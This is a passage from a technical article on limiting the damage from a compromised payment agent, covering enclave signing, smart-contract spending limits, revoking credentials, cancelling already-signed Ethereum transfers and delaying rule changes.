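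| The caller's credentials | Limits | Limits | Limits only if a holder checks the rules | Stops what the person recognises as wrong |
| **Cost in autonomy** | None within the rules | None within the rules, which must be simple | Slower signatures, or waiting for another person | A person for every signature |

The enclave and the smart-contract account work well together for an agent that should pay small invoices on its own. The enclave can compare each payment with its invoice, and the contract limits the loss if someone extracts the key from the enclave. The owner can reserve the device for changing the limits and for large payments.

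### Revoking access

If an attacker has only the agent's credential, the owner can shut him out by replacing it. Credentials that expire after an hour or a day limit the damage even if nobody notices the theft.

If the attacker controls the host, withdrawing the enclave's permission to decrypt may not stop it from signing. KMS will reject its next decryption request, but an enclave that is already running may still have the signing key in memory. The owner also has to stop the enclave, if necessary by shutting down its parent instance from the AWS account.

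The address of a basic blockchain wallet is derived from its key, so if someone steals the key, the owner has to move the money to a new address. With a smart-contract account, the owner can remove the agent's key from the contract and leave the money where it is. If someone steals a key that signs software, everyone who checks its signatures has to stop accepting the old public key.

None of these steps cancels a signature that the attacker already has. In Wang's design, the owner can freeze an agent so that the signer stops signing for it, but transactions already signed and permissions already granted remain valid. A signed Ethereum transfer has no expiry date, so anyone who holds it can submit it until the account has used the transfer's transaction number.

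The owner can cancel such a transfer by signing a harmless transaction with the same transaction number and getting it onto the blockchain first. He can cancel a spending permission by setting its amount to zero. Both steps require the wallet's signing key, so an owner who destroys the key in a panic can no longer cancel either one. Moving the money to another address protects it from old signatures, but he should then abandon the old address, because an unlimited permission would also cover new deposits.

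In *Release-Bound Withdrawal Authorization for Bitcoin Custody*, Wang deducts a payment from the budget when the signature leaves the signer, not when the payment reaches the blockchain. Otherwise, an attacker could collect signatures for days without using up the budget and submit them all at once. Wang also tested a cap on signed payments that the network hasn't yet confirmed. With a cap of 60,000 satoshis, the signer refused a second payment of 50,000 while the first was still pending. Without the cap, the signer approved both.

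A built-in delay gives the owner time to act. Few trading agents could wait a day for each payment, but a delay on changes to the rules is easier to accept. *Lessons Not Learned* gives the time at which attackers gained or changed a privilege in seven thefts, and in four of them the money was gone within an hour of that time. If a smart-contract account alerted the owner at once to any higher limit or new recipient, and waited a day before applying it, the owner would have time to cancel the change.
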